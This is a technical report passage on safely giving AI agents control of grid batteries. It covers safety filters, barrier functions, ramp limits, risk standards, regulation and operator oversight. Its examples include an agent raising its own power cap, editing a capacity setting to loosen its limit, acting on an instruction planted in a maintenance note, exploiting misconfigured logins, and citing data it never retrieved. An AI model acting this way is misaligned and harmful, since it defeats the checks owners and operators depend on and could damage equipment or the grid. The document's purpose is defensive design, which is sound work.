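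*A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) proposes basing the model's tuning advice on measured responses, known delays, controller limits and the results of validation tests. It also cites experiments in which a language model with 7 billion parameters did much better than one with 3 billion at writing objectives for a predictive controller. Running a small model on the plant's own computer avoids dependence on the cloud but does not by itself make the model's advice reliable.

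Setpoints are easier to check because the filter receives a number in megawatts and can calculate its effect on stored energy and power. Du and Chan classify issuing setpoints, like tuning, as supervision. They recommend direct control by a language model only "rarely", for slow plants that tolerate delay, and they find no guarantees for it.

Their mathematical argument for supervision treats the model's mistakes as a disturbance:

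θ = θ* + δ

Here θ is the setting the model chose, θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the error. If the controller tolerates disturbances of limited size and δ has a known limit, the plant's deviation is limited too. Du and Chan acknowledge that nobody has established a reliable limit for δ, because a language model can be confident when it is wrong. A filter outside the model supplies a limit. If the model writes 400 MW instead of 40 MW, a filter with a 60 MW maximum either rejects the command or reduces it to 60 MW.

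### Control barrier functions

A fixed maximum is crude, because discharging at 60 MW may be harmless when the battery is full but excessive when it is nearly empty. Control barrier functions make the limit depend on the plant's state. They start from a function h that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a battery that must hold at least 20 MWh, h = E − 20, where E is the stored energy in MWh.

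The mathematician Nagumo showed in the 1940s that, under mild conditions, a system stays in its safe region exactly when h does not decrease at the edge. This leaves open how fast the system may approach the edge. Control barrier functions extend the condition to the whole region:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero at the edge and grows with the margin, so the rate at which the battery may lose margin falls to zero as it approaches the edge. Ames, Xu and colleagues demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in cars in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

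Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe how to turn the condition into a filter. Of the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the original controller's request. With a single setpoint, it reduces any request above the cap to the cap. The method works only if every safe state has at least one permitted command. The energy floor meets this requirement because the battery can always stop discharging. A temperature limit may not meet it, because hot cells can keep warming after the current stops.

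Plant computers act in steps, and Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, adapted the method accordingly. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the rule as:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

If the system starts in the safe region and every command obeys the rule, it stays there at every later step. A smaller γ keeps it further from the edge.

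### The filter at work on the battery

Suppose the 100 MW battery has 26 MWh stored, a floor of 20 MWh, five-minute steps and a discharge efficiency of 0.95. The stored energy after one step at power p is:

E(next) = E − p · Δt/η

The step Δt is 1/12 of an hour, and η is the efficiency. The simple dispatch formula given earlier counted losses during charging. This one counts them during discharge, because the filter needs to know how much energy leaves the cells. To stay at or above the floor, the battery may discharge at no more than:

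p ≤ (26 − 20) × 0.95 × 12 = 68.4 MW

A barrier rule with γ = 0.5 would let the battery use only half of its remaining margin in each step. The stored energy would then have to stay at or above 23 MWh, which lowers the cap to 34.2 MW. An agent that asks for 40 MW would get the full amount under the plain floor but only 34.2 MW under the barrier rule.

If the agent keeps requesting 40 MW, the plain floor allows 40, then 28.4, then 0 MW in successive intervals. The barrier rule allows 34.2, then 17.1, then about 8.6 MW, so output tapers off. The taper can be expensive during a price spike. At Australia's cap of A$20,300/MWh, the plain floor would let the battery sell 5.7 MWh in the first five minutes, and the barrier rule only half of that. The battery would have to sell the other half, worth about A$58,000 at that price, in later intervals, when the price might be lower. With γ = 1, the barrier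 rule is the same as the plain floor.

The caution matters more when the measurements are wrong. Suppose the BMS reports 26 MWh but the cells hold only 22 MWh, an error of 2% of the battery's capacity. Discharging for five minutes at 68.4 MW would leave 16 MWh, well below the floor, while discharging at 34.2 MW would leave 19 MWh. Further steps under the barrier rule would also bring the battery close to 16 MWh, so the rule only allows more time to notice the error.

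An engineer who knows that the error never exceeds 4 MWh can subtract that maximum first. The filter then uses 22 MWh, and the caps fall to 22.8 MW for the plain floor and 11.4 MW for the barrier rule. Often no maximum is known. In *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues study random disturbances of unlimited size. An engineer can calculate the probability of staying safe under such disturbances but can't guarantee safety.

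A filter that acts every five minutes also has to account for what happens between actions. Stored energy falls steadily during a discharge, so checking it at the end of the interval is enough, but temperature or voltage can peak partway through. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) bounds how much the safety condition can change within one step and adds that amount as a margin.

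The theory also covers a plant that has already left the safe region. Ames and colleagues' 2019 overview shows that commands obeying the continuous rule bring the system back. If the example battery had fallen to 18 MWh, the step rule with γ = 0.5 would require at least 19 MWh five minutes later. The filter would have to command charging that the agent never proposed, perhaps during the evening peak. An owner might prefer a filter that can only reduce discharge and leaves recovery to an operator.

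Filters can chatter, meaning that the command jumps back and forth at the edge of the permitted range. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) cites this as one reason to use Simplex, which hands control of the whole plant to the backup controller until the system recovers. Simplex needs a rule for when to switch. A formula worked out in advance is fast but can be overcautious, and computing a fresh proof for each command takes longer. For the battery, the energy formula is quick and accurate enough, but checking cell temperature may need a simulation.

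### Ramp limits, expiry and locked settings

The filter also needs a ramp limit, because the energy cap does not limit how fast the power changes. The two limits can conflict. Suppose the battery is discharging at 50 MW and the agent may change its setpoint by at most 10 MW per step. It can then go no lower than 40 MW, but the barrier rule permits no more than 34.2 MW. An engineer has to decide in advance which limit takes priority. One solution is to apply the 10 MW limit only to the agent and let the filter and the fallback controller reduce power faster, for example by 10 MW a minute.

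Each setpoint also needs an expiry time, which is limited by the energy margin. The battery can deliver 5.7 MWh before it reaches the floor, which takes 8.6 minutes at 40 MW. The fallback controller's four-minute ramp from 40 MW to zero uses 1.3 MWh of that, so the setpoint has to expire within about six and a half minutes.

The timer has to run at the plant, since a timer in the cloud can't reach the equipment when the connection fails. It should restart only when a valid new command arrives, not when it receives the regular "still alive" signal that many systems send, because a separate process can keep sending that signal after the agent has frozen.

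The right fallback depends on which signal is missing:

- If only the agent is silent, a conventional optimiser can continue with the last approved schedule.
- If the site loses contact with the grid operator, the plant can ramp to zero while its inverters keep their local droop response.
- If the filter loses the BMS data, it can no longer calculate a safe discharge, and the battery should stop.

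A solar farm that loses contact might move its trackers to a position suited to the local wind, while a wind turbine can keep running under its own controller.

All these limits belong in a controller with separate credentials, where the agent can read the values but not write them. The numbers used to calculate the limits need the same protection. If the BMS reports the battery as 13% full, the filter multiplies that by a capacity of 200 MWh to get 26 MWh of stored energy. An agent that could change the capacity setting to 220 MWh would raise the stored energy estimate to 28.6 MWh and the discharge cap from 68.4 to 98 MW, without changing the 20 MWh floor.

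Checks after a command can catch errors that the filter missed. Vyas and colleagues recommend comparing the predicted course of a slow action with what happens. Discharging for five minutes at 34.2 MW should lower the stored energy by 3 MWh. If the BMS shows a drop of only 1 MWh while the grid meter confirms the discharge, one of the instruments or the efficiency figure is wrong. The agent should then lose write access until someone finds out which.

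### How much protection the layers add up to

Safety engineers estimate the combined effect of several safeguards by multiplying their failure probabilities. Suppose the agent issues one harmful command a year, the filter misses one in ten of them, and the BMS trip fails to disconnect the battery one time in 100. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for an agent at a battery. They give:

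1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 harmful events a year, or one in 1,000 years

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If every harmful command results from a faulty temperature sensor that reports hot cells as cool, a filter that reads the same sensor will accept all of those commands. The filter then adds no protection, and the estimate rises to one event in 100 years.

The BMS trip may also use that sensor. If only 1% of harmful commands came from a fault that gave all three a false reading, those commands alone would cause one event every 100 years, ten times the original estimate. A second temperature sensor of a different type, connected only to the protection system, could therefore improve safety more than a better agent or filter.

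IEC 61511, the process industry's functional safety standard, limits how much risk reduction an engineer may claim for an ordinary control system. It was not written for batteries, but it is a useful benchmark. The 2003 edition required the claimed reduction to be below a factor of 10, and any larger claim meant designing the system to the standard's full requirements (IEC, 2003). The limit is now 10 or less, according to Ed Marszal, a member of the American standards committee, on the podcast of his consultancy, Kenexis. The example filter, which stops nine in ten harmful commands, is at this limit. The BMS trip reduces risk by a factor of 100, so it needs a full safety design.

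Marszal illustrates the rules with an industrial heater whose tubes can melt if liquid stops flowing through them. The control system can respond to low flow by turning the flame down to a minimum. This response counts as a safeguard if the problem is a failed pump, but not if it is a faulty flow sensor that the response itself relies on.

When the ordinary control system causes the dangerous situation, the standard allows credit for only one further safeguard in that system. This rule would plausibly apply to an agent acting through the EMS. If the filter and the BMS trip both counted as ordinary control equipment, the owner could claim credit for only one of them, and the estimate would be one event in ten years.

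| Invented case | Calculation | Harmful events |
|---|---|---|
| All safeguards independent | 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | One in 1,000 years |
| A shared sensor misleads agent and filter every time | 1 × 1 × 0.01 | One in 100 years |
| In 1% of cases, a shared sensor also misleads the BMS trip | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 | About one in 91 years |
| BMS trip is independent but lacks a full safety design | 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | One in 100 years |
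| Filter and BMS trip both count as ordinary control | 1 × 0.1 | One in 10 years |

The standard also sets a minimum for the first number in the calculation. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal explains that engineers may not assume an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. He considers this limit pessimistic for most control loops but defends it, partly because staff can often change such loops without a formal review. A cloud provider's unannounced update to a language model is a similar change. The invented rate of one harmful command a year is about 11 times the minimum, but without operating data an owner can't tell whether it is high or low.

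Independence also has to cover programming access. Under IEC's 2003 text, neither a failure of non-safety functions nor programming access to them may be able to cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. An agent may therefore have permission to program the EMS only if nothing it changes there can disable the BMS trip. Running two copies of the controller doesn't help much either. Marszal points out that a hot standby, which takes over when the main controller fails, is useless if nothing detects the failure.

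### What limits at one plant miss

A filter that checks one command at a time can allow damage that builds up over many commands. Suppose a battery's warranty covers one full cycle a day, and the agent may charge or discharge it at up to 60 MW while keeping its stored energy between 20 and 200 MWh. Ignoring losses, the battery needs three hours to charge and three to discharge across that range, so the agent could run four such cycles a day. It would use up a year's allowance in about 100 days without breaking a limit. An agent could also wear down a wind turbine's yaw motors by making hundreds of small corrections a day.

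A cumulative budget solves part of this. The filter could cap discharge at 200 MWh a day, or count cycles at high temperature more heavily because they age the cells faster. The running total has to be stored outside the agent's memory, or a restart could reset it.

Correlated behaviour across sites is harder to control because no single plant's filter can detect it. If forty 100 MW batteries all switch from charging at full power to discharging at full power, each changes its output by 200 MW, and their combined output changes by 8,000 MW. Each battery may have enough stored energy, cool cells and a valid command, in which case all forty filters accept the change.

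A shared price forecast, a shared language model or a faulty software update could cause such a switch. Du and Chan warn that one wrong configuration can misdirect many control loops at once, and that errors can spread between connected agents before anyone detects them. They find that researchers have almost never proved that such groups are stable. Sha and colleagues noted in 1995 that copies of the same software offer no protection against a design error, because every copy contains it. This applies to forty batteries run by copies of the same agent, and to a language model whose commands are checked by a second copy of the model.

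Local ramp limits help even though no filter has data on the whole grid. If each battery may change by at most 10 MW a minute, the full swing takes 20 minutes, and the forty together change by at most 400 MW a minute. Staggering the starts slows the swing further. If one battery starts each minute, no more than 20 ramp at the same time, and the fastest combined change is 200 MW a minute. The whole swing then takes about an hour, which gives the grid operator more time to adjust other plants.

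Staggering should apply only to scheduled changes. When a large power station fails, the grid needs every battery's droop response at once, and a deliberate delay would make the disturbance worse.

An owner of all forty batteries could also set a limit for the whole fleet. With a limit of 1,000 MW per five minutes, each battery could change its output by 25 MW per interval, and the swing would take 40 minutes. If the batteries have different owners who bought the same software, no single owner can enforce that limit, but the grid operator can by including ramp limits in its dispatch instructions. The software vendor can reduce the risk by installing each update at one or two sites and waiting before it updates the rest.

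Grid-level dispatch is less effective for small batteries. About 800,000 home batteries of 5 kW each would produce the same 8,000 MW swing, but grid operators do not normally send each home its own setpoint. The ramp limits and random delays would have to be in the home equipment or in the systems of the companies that control it, where the agent cannot change them.

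## What official guidance and law require, and whether human approval works

Most official documents on AI in physical plants are voluntary guidance. CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies published the most detailed guidance, on AI in operational technology, in December 2025. The European Union's AI Act is binding and will cover some AI in electricity supply from 2 December 2027, but probably not an agent that only decides when a battery charges and discharges. Both the agencies and the EU rely on people to oversee the AI. Psychologists have studied people in that role since the 1940s, and their results give reason to doubt that a person can reliably approve a fast stream of commands.

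### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to limit active control of equipment by AI "without a human in the loop", because of safety concerns and delays. The agencies do not ban such control or specify how much is too much. Their advice clearly allows an agent to recommend 40 MW of discharge, or to prepare the command for an operator to confirm. It might also allow an agent to send any setpoint up to 60 MW without approval, if the cap counts as limiting its control.

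The agencies also discuss AI that is "actively updating control logic", the second-highest of the six authority levels. They recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes in the plant's state to trigger human involvement. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice, but do not tell owners to avoid such systems.

The agencies are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. Some decisions, such as whether to keep an overheating battery module connected, are clearly about safety. The choice to discharge at 40 MW on a mild evening is normally commercial, but it becomes a safety decision when the cells are close to their temperature limit. The agencies leave owners to work out at what point that happens.

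They also prefer that the plant push data out to the AI, so the AI has no standing access to the plant network. This suits an agent that only reads data or makes recommendations, since a cloud service can receive cell temperatures every minute and alert an operator without connecting to the battery. An agent that writes setpoints also has to send them to the plant. The agencies accept "brokered" designs, in which an intermediary handles the exchange. At the battery, a computer inside the plant could collect the agent's proposed setpoint from an outside server, check it and pass it to the EMS, so the agent would never open a connection into the plant.

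If the AI fails, the plant should revert to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies want owners to set thresholds for this in advance, such as a level of performance below which the AI no longer controls the plant. They also recommend contracts that let the operator switch off AI features and require the vendor to disclose any sign that its AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action.

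An AI agent should have its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. If it uses an operator's login, an investigator can't tell whether a person or the agent sent a 60 MW command at 3 am. A separate account also lets the owner revoke the agent's access without locking out the operator.

Owners should first ask whether an established technology would work. For battery dispatch it often would, as the simple predictive controller in the year-long commercial comparison showed. Owners who still choose AI should test it on separate infrastructure, then on more realistic equipment such as a hardware-in-the-loop rig, and only then in production.

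The guidance is least helpful for agents that send commands. Both of its worked examples concern predictive maintenance, and one explicitly gives the AI read-only access. The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly address office and business computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

All of the advice is voluntary, and even the US government's own buildings lack the binding rules that some experts want. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that an industry coalition asked for baseline security requirements for operational technology owned by federal agencies, after cyberattacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. The proposal would not bind private battery owners.

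### Practices for agents that exceed their authority

In October 2026 three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten practices for incidents in which an AI agent does something its operator did not authorise. It uses the term "super intelligence (SI) agents" for systems that combine a generative model with tools and act autonomously towards a goal. An "SI control incident" occurs when such an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. One of its examples is an agent that manipulates physical actuators in unauthorised ways.

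The definition would separate three mishaps at the 100 MW battery:

- The agent raises its own cap from 60 to 100 MW, although nobody told it to. This is a control incident.
- The agent raises the cap because an attacker planted an instruction in a maintenance note. The agencies treat this as an instructed action, so they would not count the agent as the primary cause.
- The agent discharges at 60 MW, as its permissions allow, and overheats an ageing module. It has broken no rule, so this is not a control incident either.

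An owner who recorded only control incidents would therefore miss ordinary bad commands, which are the most likely failure of an agent with properly enforced limits.

The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Operators are advised to give an agent only the access it needs, restrict its network connections to an approved list and route them through a monitored gateway. They should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. At a battery, that could mean a forgotten maintenance login on an inverter. Both people and AI should test these controls, but AI should do so only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. A battery owner would have to run an AI test on a disconnected copy of the control system.

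The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but add that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy them. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes a particular focus on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The agencies recommend a shutdown mechanism. In a software test, terminating the agent usually ends the problem, but a battery continues to follow its last setpoint after the agent is terminated, so the shutdown also has to start the fallback controller.

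These practices are also voluntary. They include contacting affected parties and notifying the government, but Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that they leave victims exposed.

### Standards for safety, security and the grid

Functional safety engineers have guidance on AI but no requirements yet. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, distinguishes three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. An agent controlling a battery that has an independent BMS trip is an example of the second case. If the agent decided when to disconnect a module, it would be inside the safety function, and its errors would count against that function's reliability target.

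ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that will set requirements, is in preparation. According to the British standards body BSI, the existing general standards for functional safety do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for all three uses. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Until the specification appears, an owner who puts a learned model inside a safety function has to argue much of the safety case from first principles.

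IEC 62443, the main international series of standards on industrial cybersecurity, is more mature, but it is designed to protect plants from attack and misuse. Engineers group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control the channels between them. An owner could put the agent in its own zone and allow it one channel, for sending setpoints to the EMS. The four security levels are based on the skill and resources of the attacker, and range from protection against accidental misuse to protection against attacks by well-funded specialists. They do not measure whether an authorised agent makes good decisions. The system-level requirements date from 2013, long before language models could operate software tools.

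NERC, which writes and enforces reliability standards for North America's high-voltage grid, has neither approved nor prohibited AI in real-time operations. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a response to the Department of Energy, focuses on the potential benefits of AI for reliability. A February 2026 commentary on Energy Central, a power industry website, points out that NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards mostly predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against it. The commentary adds that utilities still have to consider the new risks when AI works with systems that monitor or control the grid.

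Existing rules can also miss changes to an AI model. CIP-010 requires utilities to record a baseline of the software on important systems and to authorise changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor can update a model and change how an AI tool behaves without altering the baseline. An operator's assistant could then start giving different advice while the utility's records show no change.

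Those baseline rules apply only to systems that NERC classes as medium or high impact, and a single 100 MW battery is normally low impact. A control room that runs at least 1,500 MW of generation within one interconnection is medium impact, so a large fleet's control room can come under stricter rules than any of its sites. NERC also requires grid operators to staff their real-time control desks with certified people, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each setpoint of a privately owned battery.

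### Does the EU AI Act cover a battery agent?

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating certain critical infrastructure, including electricity supply. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and make human oversight possible. Owners who use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them.

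These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an EU amending regulation, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's summary, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Whether a battery agent is covered depends on the meaning of "safety component". The original Act defined it as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment narrowed the first part of this definition, which now covers software only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety. The Act's preamble adds that safety components of critical infrastructure directly protect the infrastructure or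 people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Examples include systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in data centres.

An agent that only dispatches the 100 MW battery would probably fail this test and so fall outside the high-risk category. Its purpose is to earn revenue or balance the grid, while the battery management system protects the cells. The battery also cannot operate normally without some form of dispatch.

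The argument for including a dispatch agent relies on the other part of the definition, since a faulty agent could endanger people. That would be hard to show for an agent controlling one battery with a working BMS, but easier for one controlling so many batteries that a mistake could cut off a city's power. The Parliament's summary describes the revised definition in terms of an AI system's likely negative impact, so the argument can still be made.

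The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) support a narrow reading of the high-risk category. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's analysis, calls them a "narrow gateway" because an infrastructure system must meet several conditions at once to count as high-risk. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission resisted pressure for a broad reading. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

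Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that a system in a listed category can be exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm. Under the EU AI Act, this exemption covers limited roles, such as narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. An agent that drafts a schedule for an operator is more likely to qualify than one that sends setpoints.

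| Task at the battery | Authority level | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide when to charge and discharge | Write within limits | Probably not | The purpose is commercial, and the BMS protects the cells |
| Reduce power in warm cells to preserve the warranty | Write within limits | Probably not | The purpose is to extend equipment life |
| Reduce power in warm cells to prevent a fire | Write within limits | Probably | The purpose is to protect people |
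| Warn staff of a cell fault that could cause a fire | Read | Probably | The purpose is to protect people, even though the agent sends no commands |
| Change the temperature at which the BMS disconnects a module | Act on safety functions | Very probably | The agent controls a protective function |

These classifications assume that the battery counts as critical infrastructure. The high-risk category is a poor guide to physical authority, because it may include software that only watches for faults and exclude an agent that moves 100 MW. Two agents could send the same command to warm cells and be classified differently because their providers described different purposes. Providers therefore have a reason to describe a safety feature as warranty protection, although a regulator could also look at their manuals and advertising.

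### Three positions on an agent's authority

Grid operators and researchers have most consistently supported limiting AI to advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as decision support that gives operators real-time insights and recommendations. *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024), from the American national laboratory PNNL, favours AI with human expertise in the loop. The best argument for this position is that a person may have information that the model lacks, such as that a technician is still working behind a breaker. The owner also keeps much of the benefit of AI when agents only advise. OATI's agents, as Khuhro describes them, watch for new problems during critical outages and answer questions about procedures with citations, without operating any equipment.

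However, ERCOT does not require human approval for all automation. Its conventional dispatch software sends base points without an operator approving each one. The argument for limiting AI to advice therefore rests on distrust of learned models issuing commands, and it is weaker when conventional code can check those commands.

Joksan Flores of Itential, a company that sells automation software, argues in *Agentic Operations for Electric Utilities in Deterministic Infrastructure Control* that agents should act within fixed limits. They may choose from approved workflows but may not invent new ones. He gives the example of an agent that mistakes disrupted network traffic for a cyberattack while solar exports are high. The agent changes access rules at several substations and blocks some of the data that regulates voltage. The voltage controls then respond to inaccurate information and make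 the grid less stable.

An approved workflow could cause the same damage if the agent ran it at the wrong time. Flores therefore also wants the software to check the agent's action against maintenance schedules and keep a record auditors can follow. He reports that automation cut one onboarding process from 17 manual steps to 6 stages with approval gates, and that change requests moved more than 40% faster in similar projects. These gains came from organising the work into fixed sequences, so they aren't evidence that an agent chose the right sequence.

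The strongest argument for his position is that an engineer can work out the worst permitted command in advance, which is also the reasoning behind safety filters. This argument fails when nobody can describe the safe states beforehand, or when harm builds up over many commands that are each acceptable.

Supporters of broad autonomy emphasise speed and scale. If a fault spreads in seconds, waiting for human approval can itself cause a blackout. A March 2026 commentary on Energy Central argues that manual or rules-based management struggles with extreme weather, electric transport and data centres, and that AI could coordinate responses across thousands of data points at once. Researchers and vendors told Utility Dive that AI would make power system management fully autonomous in real time. Intel similarly plans to have unstaffed facilities at its chip factories.

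This is a good argument for automation, but it doesn't show that a learned model needs authority over its own limits. Protection relays and droop control already respond within fractions of a second without machine learning. A language-model agent as slow as the one on the heater rig would act long after them. Broad autonomy would be more useful for slower problems that involve many sites, such as restoring power after a storm, but those situations are rare and there is little past data on them.

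### Three seconds per command

*Advice only* and *write after approval* both depend on a reviewer who notices bad proposals. In a fleet of 100 batteries on five-minute dispatch, each battery needs 12 decisions an hour, so the fleet needs 1,200. One operator who did nothing else would have three seconds to review each.

The average understates the difficulty because all 100 proposals arrive at once, at the start of each interval. If the operator approves one every three seconds, the last battery gets its setpoint as the interval ends. The average battery waits two and a half minutes, half the interval its command covers.

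More staff would help, but careful review would take many people. If each decision took 30 seconds, the fleet would need ten reviewers on duty at all times. CAISO's staff spend a little over three minutes on each outage request. At that pace, the fleet would need about 69 reviewers on duty at all times to approve commands that an optimiser computes in seconds.

Harmful commands would also be rare among the proposals, which makes them harder to catch. Suppose, using invented rates, that one command in 10,000 is harmful and that the reviewer catches 60% of harmful commands but wrongly rejects 1% of good ones. The fleet issues 28,800 commands a day, about three of them harmful. The reviewer stops about two of these but also rejects about 288 good commands. More than 99% of the rejections are mistakes, and a reviewer who learns this will probably start to approve almost everything. For similar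 reasons, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones.

### Studies of people who supervise machines

Attention declines quickly when people watch for rare events. In a study the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and had to report its occasional double steps. They missed roughly one in six in the first half hour and roughly one in four after that. A dispatch screen shows more information than Mackworth's dial, but an operator who approves hundreds of normal setpoints is doing a similar task.

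People also tend to trust an automated aid over other evidence, which is called automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in a simulated flight task (International Journal of Human-Computer Studies, 1999). Some participants had only gauges, and others also had a usually reliable aid that told them when to act. When the aid missed an event, participants who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, participants followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

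The participants were students, who had less training and less at stake than plant operators, but expertise does not seem to remove the problem. In a 2010 review in Human Factors, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation worst when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do in most control rooms.

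Holding reviewers accountable can reduce errors. In a later experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that participants made fewer errors when held responsible for overall performance or for accurate decisions. An owner who judges reviewers mainly by how quickly they clear the queue would give them a reason to check less carefully.

Language-model agents could make the bias worse because they give a persuasive reason for each proposal. In the greenhouse experiment, the agent cited historical data that it had never retrieved. A reviewer who saw only that explanation would have had good reason to approve the command. The display should therefore show measurements directly from the plant next to the agent's request.

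The third problem is loss of skill. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in Automatica in 1983 that automation leaves operators with the hardest situations while taking away the routine work that would keep them in practice. In a 2014 study in Human Factors, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but largely intact. They had much more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

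Evidence from medicine suggests the loss can happen quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. They reported in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology in 2025 that doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

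For a battery operator, the corresponding skill is judging whether a schedule makes sense for the price, the weather and the state of the cells. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that staff keep their manual skills and learn to check AI output against other sensors. Without that practice, manual control is a weak fallback, because staff would take over rarely and usually during a fault.

None of these studies tested people who approve an AI agent's setpoints at a battery, so their error rates do not apply directly. But the results are consistent enough that an owner should measure how many bad commands reviewers catch before claiming approval as a safeguard. Airport security software tests screeners by inserting artificial images of weapons into X-ray scans and recording whether the screeners notice them. A battery owner could similarly put test commands into the approval queue and block them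 from reaching the plant.

### Approving limits and exceptions

The usual reply is that people should approve limits in advance and review only the exceptions, rather than approve each command. An engineer might spend an afternoon setting a battery's limits: a maximum of 60 MW for charging or discharging, at least 20 MWh kept in storage, and a daily cap on energy. A second engineer could check the calculation. Ordinary code then applies the limits to every command, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers.

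If only one command in 200 needs a decision, the operator of the 100-site fleet makes six decisions an hour, or one every ten minutes. Fluence's traders already supervise battery bids in Australia in roughly this way.

The approach moves the human decision to a point where there is time to think, but the software raises an exception only for conditions that someone thought to define. It will not alert the operator to a false temperature reading within the normal range, or to a slow rise in wear unless the rules include a cumulative limit.

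Exceptions also tend to cluster. A heatwave could push 30 batteries towards their temperature limits in the same five minutes, leaving ten seconds for each decision. The system therefore needs a safe default for requests that nobody answers in time, which for a hot battery would usually mean reducing power. If the software instead approved unanswered requests, the agent would gain authority when the operators were busiest.

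Automation bias can also affect the approval of limits. An agent might show that its 60 MW cap cost the owner money during a price spike and propose raising it to 100 MW. The engineer reviewing the request can see the lost revenue but not the damage the cap prevented. The engineer might approve the increase because the last 10,000 commands caused no trouble, but those commands were carried out under the 60 MW cap and reveal little about how the cells heat at 100 MW. The request needs a new thermal calculation and a test, preferably by someone whose bonus does not depend on the battery's revenue.

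Operators also get little practice when exceptions are rare. Owners can compensate with regular drills where staff run a site without the agent. A drill would show whether the manual fallback that CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend works, including how many of the 100 sites one person can run by hand.

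## How these plants have failed without AI agents

Battery, solar and wind plants caught fire, shut down and lost contact with their operators long before anyone connected an AI agent to them. Those failures are useful evidence about agents because an actuator responds to a command the same way whether it comes from an agent, a technician or an intruder. But many of the worst failures did not involve a bad command.

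### What causes battery fires

EPRI's *BESS Failure Incident Database* lists failures since 2011 of battery energy storage systems (BESS) on the grid and at businesses, but not in homes. An incident counts only if a fault in the battery system increased the safety risk, which usually means a fire or an explosion. The database therefore leaves out cases where an operator enters a dangerous setpoint and the battery management system (BMS) blocks it.

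A root-cause study by EPRI (2024) and two partners examined the 81 incidents then in the database. Only 26 had enough information to identify a cause. The most common cause was integration, assembly and construction, which covers incompatible parts, poor installation and inadequate checks before start-up. The second most common was operation, meaning that the battery charged, discharged or rested outside its design limits. In every operational case the failure was in the controls, which include the BMS and the EMS.

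Three incidents (11%) began in the cells. Most began in the controls or in supporting equipment such as wiring, cooling, enclosures and fire suppression. Operational failures in South Korea in 2018 and 2019 account for seven of the 26 incidents (27%). Integration caused more incidents worldwide than operational failures did.

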